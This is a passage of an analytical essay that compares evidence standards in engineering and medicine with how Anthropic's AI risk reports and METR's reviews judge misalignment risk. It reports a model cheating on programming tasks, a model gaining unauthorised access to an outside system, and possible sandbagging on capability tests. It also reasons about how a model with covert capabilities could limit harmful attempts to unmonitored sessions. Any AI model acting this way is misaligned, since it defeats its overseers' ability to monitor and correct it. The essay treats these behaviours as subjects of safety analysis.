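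These conditions would exclude much of what AI researchers call verification. SobolBox, the competition tool that reports properties as proved after sampling a network's outputs, would fail the soundness condition. A proof about a neural network would also not be enough if it ignored rounding.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that such rules can't prevent a mistaken judgement about which of them apply. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a malfunction within seconds, so it had not classified the malfunction as catastrophic, and the rules therefore allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. In 2020 a US House committee attributed the crashes partly to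 financial pressure to compete with Airbus and to the regulator's delegation of oversight to Boeing employees.

### Evidence hierarchies in medicine

Medicine has gone further than engineering in ranking its methods. Since the late 1970s, medical bodies have published hierarchies of evidence, usually with randomised trials near the top, observational studies below them, and expert opinion and reasoning about biological mechanisms at the bottom.

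There is good reason to rank evidence about mechanisms low. In the 1980s doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them. Researchers later ran a randomised trial of two of these drugs. The drugs acted on the heart rhythm as expected, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An interpretability finding can mislead in a similar way, by correctly identifying a mechanism that doesn't have the expected effect on behaviour.

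A rigid ranking can also go wrong by always placing randomised trials above beliefs about mechanisms. In 2001 the *British Medical Journal* published a randomised trial by Leonard Leibovici of the effect of prayer on 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. The prayers took place four to ten years after the patients had left hospital, yet the prayer group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Most readers sensibly attributed the result to chance, whereas anyone following the ranking would have had to conclude that prayer changes the past.

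GRADE, which many guideline panels now use, makes the hierarchy of evidence less rigid. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a "high" rating and observational evidence with a "low" one. Assessors then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, likely publication bias, or indirectness, which means that the study's patients or outcomes differ from those of interest. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Evidence about smoking can therefore count as strong even though no trial has randomly assigned people to thirty years of smoking.

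Most of these adjustments apply to AI tests too. Tasks unlike real use provide indirect evidence, and a developer that reports only its reassuring evaluations creates publication bias. Medicine also faces a problem similar to evaluation awareness. Patients who know which treatment they have received may behave or report differently, so researchers routinely hide it from them. It is harder to disguise a benchmark so that a model does not recognise it as a test.

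It is less clear how much the ranking itself contributes. Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) pooled reviews that had compared randomised with observational studies, and found little difference on average between the effects the two reported. Averages can hide large errors in particular cases, but this result suggests that a weak trial shouldn't automatically outrank a careful observational study.

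Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a different rule in 2007. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Both are needed because a correlation may be due to a third factor, and a real mechanism may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by another.

The usual counterexample is Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime in 1847. The death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He had no mechanism that his colleagues would accept, and many of them rejected the practice. Defenders of the thesis can reply that he hadn't yet established the cause by the standards of his time. Even if so, the clinic had more than enough evidence to start washing hands. The thesis is much more plausible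 as a rule about when to consider a question settled than about when to take precautions.

General research on prediction favours rules more clearly. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions in medicine and psychology with predictions from a formula or other mechanical procedure. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. However, the people who built these procedures generally had many past cases with known outcomes. AI companies could probably benefit from formulas for frequent decisions, such as which flagged coding sessions to review, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes from which to derive a formula for preventing one.

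### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's series of risk reports on its own models, with reviews by METR, is the closest thing AI has to a record of case-by-case judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) found the evidence strongly reassuring only about harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without being noticed.

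In March 2026 Anthropic used roughly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. It relied on four general claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* graded separately.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
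| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion despite its doubts about the third claim. It expected the model to recognise many artificial scenarios, and thought the results from them meant little until someone measured how this recognition affected behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This cheating is very different from planning to sabotage a company, but it suggested that the assessment could have missed other misbehaviour.

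The evidence for the fourth claim was weak in places. To show that the model's abilities were limited, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

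METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which Opus 4.6 had caused no major incidents. This is real evidence because it comes from the setting that matters, but it has little bearing on a model that is waiting for a better opportunity, and it depends on people noticing incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had omitted the relevant ones. A later scan of about 481 million found no further cases as serious. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote,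 but nobody could have taken it into account in March.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's assessment of a different threat. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that models automating research posed a very low catastrophic risk.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher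 risk if there was one.

METR accepted Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, but its reasons depend on conditions that developers are working hard to remove. The measurements used to establish those conditions are also getting worse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because it was instructed to or by its own choice.

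The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that these judgements were right. If each of three reports had missed a 10% risk of one, there would still have been a 73% chance that no catastrophe occurred.

### The August report's central assumption

In February, Anthropic opened its argument about sabotage with its expectations from earlier models and its alignment assessment, but in August it opened with a different claim: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." A covert capability is the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models, for example by planning something harmful without leaving signs of it in the model's written reasoning.

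Finding no severe misalignment in earlier models or in the alignment assessment is reassuring only if such misalignment would have been visible. Anthropic argues that monitoring would probably catch harmful actions during internal use. It expects that a misaligned model would make several attempts, that some would be monitored, and that staff would detect at least one and then stop the harm. In March, METR had noted that Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its internal coding sessions. At that rate, five attempts in randomly chosen sessions have a 41% chance of including a monitored one, and twenty have an 88% chance. A model that could identify the monitored sessions could limit its attempts to the others.

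Because the same assumption supports both the assessment and the monitoring, their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Suppose a misaligned model without covert capabilities has a 5% chance of getting past the assessment and a 5% chance of getting past monitoring, while one with them has a 90% chance of each. If 10% of misaligned models have covert capabilities, each safeguard fails 13.5% of the time on average. Multiplying gives 1.8%, but the true rate at which both fail is

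$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 \approx 8.3\%.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the models with covert capabilities, so further ordinary tests would hardly reduce it. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It claims only that, if unknown pervasive misalignment exists, a resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented.

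A rule against relying on one unproved assumption in several places would have caught this problem, but setting out the argument claim by claim in the report also exposed it. METR's uncertainty about the corresponding claim in March may have helped too.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Fixed rules are supposed to be predictable and hard to bend under commercial pressure. Outsiders can see in advance what would stop a release, and a manager can't reopen the question the day before a launch. Both advantages are much smaller if the company bound by the rule can also change it.

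Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, once contained commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that a model was safe enough. Critics say that the third version abandoned them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the new design as flexibility combined with a "strong argument" and concludes that outsiders mainly have to trust the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a company would also want it if the rule had become expensive to follow.

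Even a clear threshold requires judgement when a model is close to it. The August report included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a strict rule, crossing it would have triggered a response however low the overall risk was judged to be, whereas an overall judgement treated it as one consideration among many. One can reasonably think the judgement was correct here and still worry about the precedent, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is low.

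A rule must also be put into practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. No ranking of evidence would have revealed this gap, because finding it required someone to check whether the classifiers were running.

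Outside review is the usual remedy for commercial pressure, and the terms have improved. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and October reviews, though it didn't. For the November review it could only redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in METR's companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on that study, so they saw much more than their readers could. Unlike bank examiners, they still have access only at the company's discretion.

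### Any method may raise an alarm, none alone may clear

The older fields have mostly settled on rules for what evidence people must produce and what should stop a project, but they leave the weighing of that evidence to judgement. An asymmetric rule would do the same for AI. A warning from any method could halt a release or reopen a claim, but a clean result from a single method would not be enough to approve the system or dismiss a warning from another method. This fits the finding that evidence too weak to establish a claim can still refute it.

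The cost is more false alarms. If each of $k$ independent methods raises a false alarm on a fraction $a$ of sound systems and misses a fraction $m$ of faulty ones, the rule gives

$$\text{false alarms} = 1-(1-a)^k, \qquad \text{missed faults} = m^k.$$

The table compares some possible rules for three independent methods, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 40% chance of missing a fault.

| Rule | False alarms on sound systems | Faults missed |
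|---|---|---|
| Always follow one chosen method | 5% | 40% |
| Stop if any method raises an alarm | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Stop if at least two do | 0.7% | 35.2% |
| Stop only if all three do | 0.01% | 78.4% |

Among 1,000 releases of which 20 have a serious fault, stopping on any alarm would produce about 140 false alarms and miss one fault, while requiring two alarms would produce about 7 false alarms and miss 7 faults. Stopping on any alarm therefore adds about 23 false alarms for each additional fault caught. The extra alarms are worthwhile if a false alarm means a few days of investigation and a missed fault could cause a disaster, but not if the fault is a minor bug.

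Dependence can remove most of the benefit. If all three methods always fail together, they miss 40% of faults between them, the same as one method alone. A more realistic possibility is that a quarter of faults are invisible to every method, perhaps because the model recognises all the artificial prompts that the methods share, and that each method independently misses a fifth of the others. Each method still misses 40% overall, but the three together miss

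$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2^3 = 25.6\%,$$

which is four times the figure under independence. A company that adopts the asymmetric rule therefore still needs methods with different weaknesses.

The narrow rule defended earlier gives a checked proof precedence on the property it covers. The two rules are compatible without an exception for proofs, because engineers still need tests to support a proof's assumptions, and a proof about the sandbox doesn't resolve an alarm about what the model was planning. DO-333 similarly lets developers replace many tests with proofs, but never all of them.

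Frequent false alarms also create pressure to weaken the rule. With a 14.3% false-alarm rate, a company that makes twelve sound releases a year has an 84% chance of at least one unnecessary stop. Amodei describes this kind of problem in the exchange that thezvi reproduces. Anthropic's biological safeguards miss very little, so they also block many legitimate requests, and competitors advertise their own models to biologists as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the safeguards strict so far. A company under more financial strain might raise the alarm threshold until the alarms stopped, without announcing the change.

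The rule is therefore most vulnerable when someone calls off an alarm. In Anthropic's staff survey, five people in effect raised an alarm, and all five withdrew it after the company asked them again. They may have had good reasons, but under the asymmetric rule a change of mind wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic would have had to test the model on an entry-level researcher's work.
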